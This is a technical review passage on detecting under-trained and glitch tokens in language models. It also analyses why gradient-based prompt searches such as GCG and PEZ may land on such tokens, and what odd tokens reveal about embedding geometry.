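Land and Bartolo used these effects to build what has become the standard detection method. It first sets aside unreachable tokens and partial UTF-8 tokens, then ranks the rest by an indicator computed from the model's weights, and finally prompts the model to test the most suspicious ones.

For untied models, the indicator is the length of the input row, and the shortest rows are the most suspicious. For tied models, the method looks for rows that point in the direction shared by unused tokens. This requires a few tokens that are certain to be untrained, such as the blank tokens reserved by developers or the extra rows that some matrices have beyond the end of the vocabulary. The average of their output rows is the reference vector

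$$u_{\mathrm{ref}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}o_i$$

where *R* is the set of known untrained tokens. The indicator for any token *w* is its cosine distance from this reference:

$$C_w=1-\frac{o_w\cdot u_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\lVert o_w\rVert\,\lVert u_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert}$$

A value of 0 means that the token's row points in the same direction as the reference, and 1 means that the two are perpendicular, so the tokens with the lowest values are the most suspicious. Because all the rows of Gemma's matrix are very similar, Land and Bartolo also tried first subtracting the average of all rows or removing their main common direction. Neither change improved the results consistently.

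The ranking has no natural cut-off, so the method takes the most suspicious 2% of tokens and tests each with three prompts. The first shows a device that repeats its input exactly, with about twenty examples that all use the tested token. The second asks an assistant what the token means, and the third repeats the token several times in a row for the model to continue. The model generates three tokens after each prompt. If the tested token's probability stays below 1% at all of these positions, the method counts it as confirmed under-trained. This is a strict test, because an ordinary token would be the obvious next word in such prompts.

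To check the indicators, Land and Bartolo compared them with how often each token appeared in the first epoch of OLMo v1.7's training. The two correlated strongly across ten orders of magnitude, so the indicators track token frequency in general as well as identifying unused tokens. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompt test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed. Of these, 175 were among the 993 tokens in the top 2%, so testing only that 2% would have found 92% of the failures.

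In most models, between 5% and 50% of the tested tokens failed, which is 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Because only 2% of the vocabulary was tested, the method could not confirm more than that. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so many tokens further down the ranking would probably have failed too. The count depends on the model as well as its vocabulary. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a tokenizer, but Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and Gemma 7B had 800.

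The prompt test can misclassify individual tokens. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a start-of-text token that its indicators show to be well trained. The model receives this token as input but never has to predict it, and the token's probability in the test stayed around one in a hundred million. Conversely, a token that the model can repeat after twenty examples may still cause errors in ordinary use. For a token search, the indicators may be more relevant than the test, since a searched token enters the model through its input embedding and the model does not have to reproduce it.

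### GlitchHunter

Other studies start from the model's behaviour and call any token it handles badly a glitch token. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven chat models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length in characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks on it. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 tokens in three tokenizers.

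Many of these are probably not under-trained. They include "wurden", a common German verb form that Llama-2-13B-chat repeated as "werden". Li and colleagues found that each model's glitch tokens made up, on average, between 2.1% and 3.4% of all tokens in three public datasets of instructions and conversations, so some of them must be common. Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat also shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, even though they have the same tokenizer.

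Li and colleagues also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and saw that most glitch tokens lay close together. Their detection tool, GlitchHunter, uses this pattern to avoid testing every token. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in embedding space, divides the network into clusters, and tests 5% of the tokens in each. It keeps the clusters where enough of the sampled tokens fail, builds a new network from only the tokens in those clusters, and repeats the process until the set stops shrinking.

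On eight open models, 99.44% of the tokens GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens by the three-task definition (its precision), and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens (its recall). It took an average of 73 minutes per model instead of 365. The published algorithm tests only a sample of each cluster and then reports the whole cluster, which makes such high precision hard to explain. Over a third of glitch tokens lay outside the clusters it kept, so closeness in embedding space helps find glitch tokens but misses many of them.

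### GlitchProber

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared how Llama-2-7B-chat processed prompts with glitch tokens and prompts with normal ones, and found differences in attention weights and in the activity of the layers' feed-forward networks. These differences were largest in the later layers, 19 to 31. The tool labels a random tenth of the vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token, then trains a classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activity. It runs the classifier on the remaining tokens, prompts the model to repeat each one flagged, and keeps only those the model fails to repeat.

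This last step guarantees the tool's precision of 100%, since the repetition task is also the definition of a glitch token in the study. Average recall over five models was 64.47%. A better measure of the classifier itself is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. In one comparison, it averaged about 0.86 with the final check and 0.52 without it, so the internal activity alone does not separate the two groups well. (The study's main comparison with other methods gives an average of 0.78 for the complete tool.)

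In the same comparison, GlitchHunter's recall was 26.52%, compared with the 63.20% that Li and colleagues had reported. The two evaluations used different models and different definitions. The table shows how many tokens each study found in Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000. The first row is for the base model and the others are for the chat version. The figure for Li and colleagues follows from their reported recall.

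| Study | Criterion | Tokens found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Short input embedding, and probability below 1% in all repetition prompts | 20 | 0.06% |
| Li and colleagues | Fails to repeat, spell or measure the token | about 2,300 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fails to repeat the token | 6,425 | 20% |

One task produced almost three times as many failures as a set of three tasks that includes it, probably because the prompts were worded differently. Li and colleagues showed the model several solved examples and started the answer for it, while Zhang and colleagues used a bare question, which a model can fail by adding a space or changing a capital letter. Most of the 6,425 tokens are therefore unlikely to be under-trained, and a search that excluded them all would lose a fifth of the vocabulary.

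### Counts for current models

The same gap appears in newer models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, ran the three tasks on the full vocabularies of ten models, including members of the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 families. On average, 14.88% of tokens failed at least one task, with 22,026 failing (17.17%) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 29,451 (11.86%) in Qwen3.8-27B. In 2024, Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, or about 0.4% of a vocabulary the same size as Llama 3.1's.

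This is not evidence that vocabularies have become worse, because a model receives a token's number instead of its letters, which makes counting or spelling out the letters difficult even for tokens it has seen many times. Some of the failures do look like leftovers of BPE merging. For example, one of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens is "rastructure", which the tokenizer uses as a step towards "Infrastructure".

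The audit by Liu and colleagues is closer to the original question because it looks for rows that were never trained. Some affected tokens come from languages that were rare in the training data, including Telugu and Basque word pieces in Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1. Others are code fragments that end in a carriage return, the same kind of token that was under-trained in Mistral's models in 2024. Kimi-Linear-48B-Base has near-zero rows for its chat-template markers, which apparently did not occur in its pretraining text.

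The audit reports how many models are affected, but not how many tokens in each, and it can only find tokens whose rows weight decay has shrunk. It misses all under-trained tokens in tied models, as well as those that occurred a few times in training, which is enough to keep a row from vanishing. The true share of models with under-trained tokens is therefore higher than the 23% it found. Land and Bartolo found at least a few such tokens in every model they tested.

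## Why searches end on under-trained tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered " SolidGoldMagikarp" and similar tokens by accident in January 2023. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* says they were working on a method for generating prompts when the same few odd tokens kept appearing. The formulas behind token search give some reason to expect such tokens in the results, but hardly anyone has counted how often they occur.

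### Odd tokens near the cluster centres

Rumbelow and Watkins searched for inputs that make a language model as likely as possible to produce a chosen completion. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers when they adjust an image step by step to maximize the classifier's confidence that it shows a goldfish. Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can, so Rumbelow and Watkins optimized vectors in embedding space, with constraints that kept the vectors close to the embeddings of real tokens.

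The method relies on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. To explore this, the researchers applied k-means clustering to the embeddings, which divides them into a chosen number of groups and places a centre at the average of each group. Many clusters contained related words. The researchers then looked up the real token nearest to each centre, expecting it to be typical of its cluster.

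The same few tokens, including " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", were nearest to the centres of many clusters, though they rarely belonged to those clusters. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

The researchers found that these tokens lay closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in GPT-2 small and GPT-J. Their first guess, that the tokens had the shortest embeddings, was wrong.

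A small example shows why a token in the middle of the vocabulary comes up so often. Suppose three tokens each lie at a distance of 1 from the overall average, in perpendicular directions. The centre of this cluster is 0.58 from the overall average but 0.82 from each of the three tokens. A token at the overall average is therefore nearer to the cluster's centre than any of the three tokens is.

More generally, suppose the members of a cluster lie at distance *R* from the overall average and their centre lies at distance *ρ* from it. The mean squared distance from the members to their centre is then *R*² − *ρ*², while a token at the overall average has a squared distance of *ρ*². The middle token is closer than a typical member if

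$$\rho^2<R^2-\rho^2,\quad\text{that is,}\quad \rho<\frac{R}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71\,R$$

In a loose cluster, averaging cancels most of the differences between members and leaves the centre near the middle of the vocabulary. A cluster of very similar tokens has its centre further out, so its own members are nearest. K-means assigns each token to only one cluster, but one token can be the nearest to many centres, which explains why the odd tokens were usually not members of the clusters they seemed to represent.

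The same tokens also dominated lists of the nearest neighbours of ordinary tokens. A reader told Rumbelow and Watkins that this is a known effect called hubness. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

GPT-2 XL has the same vocabulary, but its odd tokens are among the furthest from the average, and common words such as " It" and " There" are the closest. Looking up cluster centres in GPT-2 XL should therefore return mostly common words. The lookup favours tokens near the average, which include under-trained tokens only in some models.

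The odd tokens came from looking up the tokens nearest to cluster centres, not from the generated prompts. The discovery shows that a nearest-token lookup, which some search methods perform at every step, can return such tokens, but it does not show that optimized prompts contain them.

### Projecting vectors onto tokens

Methods that optimize vectors freely usually turn them into tokens by projection, which replaces a vector *x* with the vocabulary entry whose embedding is nearest:

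$$\mathrm{Proj}(x)=\arg\min_{w}\lVert x-E_w\rVert$$

Projecting only once, after optimization, works badly. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trained soft prompt lost much of its effect when researchers replaced its vectors with the nearest tokens. Other methods project after every update, but they can get stuck. Suppose there are two tokens, at 0 and 1 on a line, and the search starts at 0. If an update moves the vector to 0.2, the nearest token is still the one at 0, so projection moves the vector back to 0, and the same happens after every later update of that size.

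Wen and colleagues' method, called PEZ, avoids this by keeping the unprojected vector. At each step, it projects a copy of the current vector *p* onto the nearest token, runs the model on that token and computes the gradient there. It then applies the gradient to the original vector:

$$p\leftarrow p-\gamma\,\nabla\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathrm{Proj}(p)\bigr)$$

where γ is the step size. In the example, the vector moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and at 0.6 the projection switches to the second token. The idea comes from methods for training neural networks with weights of only two possible values, which also keep a continuous version of each weight in the background.

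Between two tokens, the vector *p* may pass through parts of the space where the nearest token has nothing to do with either of them. This is where under-trained tokens have an advantage. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert x-E_w\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot E_w+\lVert E_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every token, and the other two are close to zero for a token with a near-zero embedding. A trained token is nearer to *x* than that token only if 2*x* · *E*_w is larger than the squared length of *E*_w, which means *x* must reach more than halfway along the trained token's embedding. If *x* doesn't reach halfway along any trained embedding, it projects to the near-zero token.

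In a space with thousands of dimensions, most directions are almost perpendicular to every embedding. Suppose 50,000 trained embeddings have equal length and point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A vector in another random direction would be nearer to the near-zero token than to any of these embeddings until it was between seven and eight times as long as they are.

Real searches are less extreme, because PEZ starts from the embeddings of real tokens and gradients don't point in random directions. The argument applies only to models whose unused embeddings have shrunk to almost nothing or lie near the middle of the vocabulary's embeddings.

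In their main experiments, Wen and colleagues used PEZ to search for eight-token captions that match an image according to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They describe the results as a mixture of real words and gibberish. The caption for one picture included "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main things it showed, and other captions contained emoji that fitted the scene. Wen and colleagues do not report how many of the tokens PEZ selects are under-trained.

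In another test, PEZ could choose tokens only from a bank of artist names and phrases common in image prompts. The average similarity between the target images and the images generated from the captions rose on all four datasets, for example from 0.711 to 0.740 on a collection of AI-generated art. The bank's terms suit such images particularly well, so the improvement does not show that odd tokens had been limiting the search.

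Looking up the closest tokens can favour both ends of the frequency range outside token search too. When McCormick (2025) compared vectors from GPT-2 with the vocabulary, the closest matches were often all very frequent tokens or all very rare ones, such as "RandomRedditor" and "SolidGoldMagikarp", and he filtered these results out. He links this to GPT-2's built-in bias for or against predicting each token, whatever the input.

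### Ranking tokens by the gradient

GCG shortlists tokens by score rather than looking up the nearest one. It keeps those with the highest −*E*_w · *g*, where *E*_w is the embedding of token *w* and *g* is the gradient. A token with a near-zero embedding scores almost 0 whatever the gradient is, so its rank depends entirely on the other tokens' scores.

The average score of the trained tokens is −*μ* · *g*, where *μ* is their average embedding. In real models, embeddings often share a component, so this average can be well above or below zero. If trained embeddings had nothing in common, *μ* would be close to zero and a token with a near-zero embedding would rank in the middle.

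Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trained tokens' scores follow a normal distribution with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A near-zero token's score of 0 is then four standard deviations above the average, and in a vocabulary of 32,000, only about one trained token would score higher. The table shows how quickly the rank changes with the distance between 0 and the average score.

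| Average score of trained tokens | Standard deviations below 0 | Trained tokens that score above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16,000 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 5,100 |
| −1 | 2 | 730 |
| −1.5 | 3 | 43 |
| −2 | 4 | 1 |

With a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, as in Akar's experiments, a near-zero token makes the list if the trained tokens' average score is at least 2.4 standard deviations below 0. If the gradient points the opposite way, the trained tokens score +2 on average and the near-zero token ranks last or almost last. The formula therefore favors under-trained tokens at some steps and positions and disfavors them at others.

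All near-zero tokens have practically the same score, so they enter the shortlist together. In Liu and colleagues' audit, OLMoE-1B-7B has 251 near-zero embeddings, so these tokens could fill almost all of the shortlist's 256 places when 0 is a high enough score. Their embeddings are also practically identical, so swapping any of them into the same position gives the model nearly the same input. The search would then use many of its exact tests on what is effectively one candidate.

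The search doesn't necessarily pick a token that makes the shortlist. GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the best estimated effect on the loss, even if all of them are predicted to raise it, and then selects among candidates by computing their actual loss. Substituting a near-zero token effectively blanks out the position, because the token contributes almost no information of its own. This could give the lowest loss when the current token and most alternatives push the activations away from the target.

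The linear estimate may also be more accurate for near-zero tokens, because swapping them in changes the input less. Replacing an embedding of length 1 with a near-zero vector moves the input by about 1, compared with 1.41 for a perpendicular embedding of the same length.

The argument differs for tied models because the embeddings of their under-trained tokens have ordinary lengths and point in a similar direction, *u*. The scores of these tokens are therefore all close to −*u* · *g*, so the tokens rise and fall in the ranking together. Depending on the gradient, their scores can be far above or below 0. This case applies to Akar's searches on Gemma-2-2B.

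All of this follows from the scoring formula, and no one appears to have tested it on a real search. A test would take little extra compute because GCG already scores every token at every step. Researchers could record the ranks of known under-trained tokens, how often these tokens reach the shortlist, and how often the exact test selects a candidate that contains one.

### What optimized prompts contain

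In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) examined the tokens that GCG selects. They searched for replacements for ordinary prompts that lead the model to continue in the same way. The loss measures how much less likely the original prompt's continuations become when the model receives the replacement. They ran this search on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters.

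They also trained their own small model on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. The model's tokenizer uses whole words, so none of the optimized prompts contain word fragments. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", one replacement begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends with "dancers" and a full stop.

To find out which tokens matter, Melamed and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. In the TinyStories example, removing the final full stop changed it by 16.2 on their scale, "Bee" by 2.8 and "dancers" by 0.7. Other prompts showed a similar pattern, with one very influential token and many that had little effect. In the base models, the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark. Nouns were the largest group otherwise.

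Natural prompts also depended mostly on punctuation and nouns, so these results don't distinguish optimized prompts from normal writing. The final token is important because the model predicts the continuation from that position. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) also found that the final token has a disproportionate influence, and that its role is often easy to understand even when the rest of the prompt looks like nonsense.

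The many tokens with little influence may matter more for explaining why searches end on under-trained tokens. There is little pressure to replace a token that barely affects the loss, so an odd one can remain in the prompt. A token with a near-zero embedding would work well as this kind of filler, although Melamed and colleagues did not test whether the filler tokens were under-trained.

Melamed and colleagues did measure token rarity in the two models whose training text they had access to, the TinyStories model and Pythia-1.4B. In both, the optimized prompts used rarer tokens than the original prompts. The optimized prompts also used their tokens more evenly, as measured by normalized entropy, which is 1 if a set of prompts uses all its tokens equally often and lower if a few tokens dominate.

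| Model | Original prompts | Optimized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories model | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Melamed and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be under-trained and therefore give a stronger signal during optimization. There are good reasons to doubt this for these two models. The TinyStories vocabulary comes from the model's own training text, so every word in it should occur there at least once. Pythia has very few under-trained tokens, judging by Land and Bartolo's results for a larger version with the same tokenizer.

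Any search that doesn't account for word frequency would also produce rarer tokens than natural text does. People mostly reuse a small number of common words, while most vocabulary entries are uncommon, so tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would be rarer and more evenly distributed than those in a natural prompt. Melamed and colleagues compared the frequencies only with those in natural prompts, so their result does not show that GCG selects rare tokens more often than random choice would.

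The suggested mechanism also conflicts with the scoring formula in untied models. A very short embedding makes the product with the gradient small. The token can still rank highly despite this weak signal if most other tokens have negative scores.

In the same study, simple classifiers could distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones using a small number of internal activations, even though both led to similar output. A search that matches only the output can therefore choose tokens that considerably change the internal state. ActGCG penalizes such changes wherever it has a target activation, so its suffixes might contain a different mix of tokens. Results from output-matching searches are only indirect evidence about activation-matching ones.

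### Searching for glitch tokens on purpose

A gradient search can find glitch tokens very effectively if its objective rewards them. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, built such a search on the idea that models are unsure what to say after an unfamiliar token. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a given token and supplies the beginning of the answer, so that a normal model should output the token next. They then measure the entropy of the model's prediction:

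$$H(w)=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of each possible next token *v* when the prompt contains token *w*. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is about 6.9. The search looks for tokens with high values.

GlitchMiner first removes special tokens, tokens that do not decode to valid text and unreachable tokens. From its current token *c*, it considers the 32 nearest remaining tokens in embedding space and estimates the entropy of each with the same kind of linear formula that GCG uses:

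$$\hat H(w)=H(c)+(E_w-E_c)\cdot\nabla H(c)$$

It tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, using three different prompts. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails all three times to repeat it. The tested token with the highest actual entropy becomes the new starting point, and the search continues among its neighbours.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with GlitchHunter and with Land and Bartolo's ranking on ten models. The table shows how many of the first 2,000 tokens selected by each method were glitch tokens according to the three-prompt test.

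| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 35 | 984 | 1,019 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of all ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's advantage over Land and Bartolo's ranking is large for Llama 2 and Mistral but small or absent for several other models. For Llama 3.1, GlitchMiner had found 568 glitch tokens after the first 1,000 tokens, compared with 664 for Land and Bartolo's ranking. Many of GlitchMiner's finds are probably not under-trained, because a token fails its test whenever another token is more probable, even if the difference is small. Land and Bartolo's stricter test confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B.

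Detection became less successful when the search considered more than the 32 nearest tokens, and it dropped sharply when Wu and colleagues removed the restriction to neighbours. They attribute this to the linear estimate failing over long distances, which agrees with Cardoso and colleagues' finding that gradient rankings are poor at predicting good swaps. But glitch tokens often lie close together in embedding space, so once the search has found one, staying nearby would be a good strategy even if the estimates were worthless. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

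In GlitchMiner, starting from a random token usually worked about as well as starting from the token with the shortest embedding, so a gradient search can reach glitch tokens from elsewhere in the vocabulary. This does not show that other searches reach them by accident, because a search that matches a target activation is not rewarded for uncertainty about the next token, as GlitchMiner's is. If the target comes from a coherent German answer, for example, tokens that confuse the model might well increase the loss.

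### How often under-trained tokens recur

Land and Bartolo give the most direct report of under-trained tokens in optimized prompts, briefly remarking that several of their Llama 2 examples had already appeared in earlier research on steering a model's output. Their Llama 2 examples are mostly long non-English words, such as " Mediabestanden" (Dutch for "media files") and " Portály" (Czech for "portals"). Wu and colleagues cite "Mediabestanden" as a glitch token because Llama-2-7B-chat responds with "hello world" when asked to repeat it.

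Only about one in 80 random twenty-token sequences would contain a confirmed under-trained token, so several would be unlikely to appear by chance in a small set of prompts. A few would appear in a large enough set even if the search did not favor them, but Land and Bartolo do not say how many prompts the earlier research produced or how many contained such a token. Researchers are also more likely to notice and report a strange word than an ordinary one.

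Counting under-trained tokens correctly requires separating them from tokens that only look odd in a prompt. One of Melamed and colleagues' optimized prompts for Pythia contains "URL:**", "orn" and "?).". Punctuation and word fragments like these can be common in training text, especially in web pages and code, and they look strange mainly because of the tokens around them. The same is true of ordinary words in another language. An under-trained token can look normal, as " practition" does.

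Rumbelow and Watkins collected 374 tokens that GPT models had trouble repeating, but considered only 133 of them truly weird and called their own definition fuzzy. The other 241 were mostly parts of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". A model may handle such a fragment normally within a word and fail only when it appears alone. Researchers should therefore classify the tokens in a search result by training counts or the embedding indicators from the previous section, not by appearance.

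Under-trained tokens appear in some optimized prompts, and both projection and gradient ranking can favour them under certain conditions. It is unknown whether searches select them more often than chance, and there seem to be no published counts for activation-matching searches.

The chance level varies widely between models. The table shows how often a sequence of twenty random tokens would contain at least one under-trained token, calculated from Land and Bartolo's confirmed counts.

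| Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens | Share of vocabulary | Random sequences that contain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 0.06% | 1.2% |
| GPT-J 6B | 200 | 0.4% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.4% | 8% |
| Gemma 2B | 3,161 | 1.2% | 22% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,450 | 1.6% | 28% |

These figures are minimums, because Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary. If 6 out of 30 searched suffixes contained an under-trained token, that would be about the chance rate for Gemma 2B but 16 times the chance rate for Llama 2 7B, where it would be strong evidence that the search favours such tokens.

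## What the strange tokens show about the embedding space

GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, and the embedding of each is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Almost all of this space is empty, but the network can compute an output for any point in it because it only does arithmetic on the vectors it receives. Ordinary training tests the network only at the tokens' positions. Under-trained tokens have positions too, but training hardly ever tested the network there.

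### Distances to the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins measured how far the strange tokens lie from the centroid (the average of all the embeddings) and found that this distance differs between models.

| Model | Average token | Closest token | Furthest token | A strange token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.39 | 1.53 | 5.57 | " TheNitrome", 1.54 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.84 | 1.10 | 3.34 | " TheNitrome", 3.32 |
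| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.31 | " SolidGoldMagikarp", 0.06 |

The token " TheNitrome" is at less than half the average distance from the centroid in one GPT-2 model and almost twice the average distance in the other, so closeness to the centroid is not a general sign of a glitch token.

In each model, the strange tokens all lie at nearly the same distance from the centroid. The 21 tokens closest to the centroid in GPT-2 small, mostly control characters and stray bytes, are between 1.531 and 1.537 away. The 20 furthest in GPT-2 XL are of the same kind and are between 3.321 and 3.340 away. Both models use tied embeddings, where training pushes all unused tokens in the same direction, so these tokens should form a tight cluster. Equal distances don't prove this, since the tokens could lie on different sides of the centroid. If they do form a cluster, it could end up near the centroid or far from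 it, depending on how far training moved it and where the ordinary tokens went. Land and Bartolo's method may work across models because it compares each token with known unused tokens of the same model instead of with the centroid.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the strange embeddings had barely moved from their random starting values. That is hard to reconcile with Watkins's later report, in *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), that GPT-J's centroid is 1.72 from the origin. Random starting values normally scatter around the origin, so untrained tokens should have stayed there, but GPT-J's lie next to the centroid. The measurements would make sense if the model added one shared, trained vector to every embedding. Training would then move even the tokens that never appeared, leaving them almost exactly at that vector.

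The distances also affect which kind of search finds these tokens. Looking up the nearest token favours tokens near the centroid, while GCG's gradient ranking favours those far from it. For a gradient in a random direction, a token's score typically differs from the average in proportion to its distance from the centroid. To make a shortlist of 256 out of 50,257, a token has to score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The strange tokens in GPT-2 small would almost never make the shortlist, while those in GPT-2 XL would make it about 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a typical token. Real gradients are not random, so these are only rough estimates.

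Rumbelow and Watkins also wondered whether closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. They gave each model three examples of repetition followed by one of 85 strange tokens. GPT-2 small repeated 21% of them, GPT-J 20% and GPT-2 XL 51%, while all three repeated at least 82% of ordinary words. The results fit this idea, but three models are too few to establish it. The low scores may also have other causes, since GPT-2 small was the worst at repeating ordinary words too, and GPT-J was trained on different text, in which the strange tokens may have been rarer.

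### The shape of the cloud

Nearly all of GPT-J's embeddings are about 2 from the origin and about 1 from the centroid. Watkins first described this as the intersection of two hollow spheres, but readers pointed out that a single random cloud of points looks the same in so many dimensions. The squared distance from the centre of such a cloud is a sum of 4,096 squared coordinates, whose random variations largely cancel, so distances vary by only about 1%. The distance from the origin then follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centroid:

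$$\sqrt{1.72^2+1^2}\approx 1.99$$

The centroid of GPT-J's embeddings is much farther from the origin than it would be if they pointed in random directions. The average of 50,257 randomly oriented vectors of length 2 would have a length of about 0.009, but the measured length is almost 200 times that. The embeddings therefore have a large component in common, which makes up about three quarters of a typical embedding's squared length and doesn't distinguish one token from another. The embeddings also include more outliers than a random cloud would. About 1,500 tokens are more than 10% nearer to the centroid or farther from it than usual, and in a random cloud a 10% difference would be about nine standard deviations. Many of the most extreme outliers are strange tokens.

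### Vectors that belong to no token

Watkins also tested how GPT-J responds to vectors that are not the embedding of any token, starting with shifted versions of real embeddings. One direction in the space indicates whether a word starts with H, and he subtracted increasing multiples of the " hatred" embedding's component in that direction. At ten times the component, GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike, but at 40 times the definition had become "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Evidently, an embedding can be moved far in at least some directions before GPT-J defines the word differently.

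He then prompted GPT-J to complete the phrase "A typical definition of '…' is" with a random vector between the quotation marks. He tried 100 vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid. At the centroid, the completion was "a person who is not a member of a group". At the distance where most tokens lie, the completions were mainly about members of groups, authority and states of being. They were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, where they included small round objects, holes, animals and pieces of cloth. Beyond 500, nearly all were about group membership again. Watkins called this a bizarre, primitive ontology and asked readers for explanations.

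Much of the pattern may come from how the network processes vectors. GPT-J rescales a vector to a standard length before each layer reads it, so the first layer mainly sees its direction. A vector at distance *r* from the centroid is

$$x=\mu+r\,u$$

where *μ* is the centroid and *u* is a random direction of length 1. When *r* is small, every sample points in nearly the same direction as *μ*, and the answers are nearly the same. By a distance of 20, the vector points within about five degrees of *u*, so moving further out barely changes what the first layer reads. The vector's length still matters later on, because each layer adds its output to the vector. Additions of ordinary size barely change the direction of a vector of length 500, which probably stops later layers from processing it normally.

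Watkins came to doubt that rescaling was the cause, because GPT-J also answers "a person who is a member of a group" when there is nothing between the quotation marks. This suggests that the group definitions are the model's default answer when it has no information about the word. The default depends on the prompt. When the phrase was "According to the dictionary, '…' means", about 90% of the answers near the centroid were "to be" or "to become".

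A follow-up post, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, reports many of the same answers from fifteen other models in four families. The answers are therefore less likely to reflect the particular layout of GPT-J's embeddings and more likely to come from something the models share, such as similar training text. The post does not explain why the answers recur.

Under-trained tokens produced similar answers in GPT-3. For example, GPT-3's definition of " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a person outside the dominant culture. Watkins took this as a sign that such tokens lie at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure those distances. The answers may instead occur because the tokens give the network too little information, as the empty quotation marks do.

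The evidence for an ontology is weak, since Watkins chose the keywords for his themes after reading the answers, and every prompt asked for a definition. The experiments do show that a model can write a fluent definition of a meaningless vector. Researchers who ask a model to describe a soft prompt should therefore repeat the question with random vectors and with an empty prompt in place of the soft prompt.

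### Tokens that can never score highest

A model's score for token *w* is *o*_w · *h*, where *o*_w is the token's output embedding and *h* is the model's final vector. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) prove that some arrangements of the output embeddings prevent a token from ever having the highest score.

The argument uses the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. Any point inside it is a weighted average of other points:

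$$o_w=\sum_i\alpha_i\,o_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

The token's score is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it:

$$o_w\cdot h=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(o_i\cdot h)\;\le\;\max_i\,(o_i\cdot h)$$

For example, let three tokens have the output embeddings (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and let a fourth have (0.2, 0), which lies inside their triangle. If *h* is (1, 0), the fourth token scores 0.2 and the first scores 2. If *h* is (−1, 0), the fourth scores −0.2 and the second and third each score 1. Whatever *h* is, another token scores at least as high as the fourth, so the fourth token's probability never exceeds one half.

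Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small language models trained on Wikipedia articles. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate method. For each word, they found the highest probability the model gave it anywhere in the training text, then averaged the 500 largest of these values in each group. The table shows the results for one type of model.

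| Dimensions | Words classified as inside | Average maximum, inside | Average maximum, not inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |

Demeter and colleagues adjusted their method until it classified at least 1,000 words as inside, so the number of such words is not evidence of the effect. The difference in probability is more convincing, although rare words also tend to have short embeddings and low probabilities. In another model, among words with embeddings of similar length, those classified as inside still reached lower probabilities on average (1.4% versus 4.1%).

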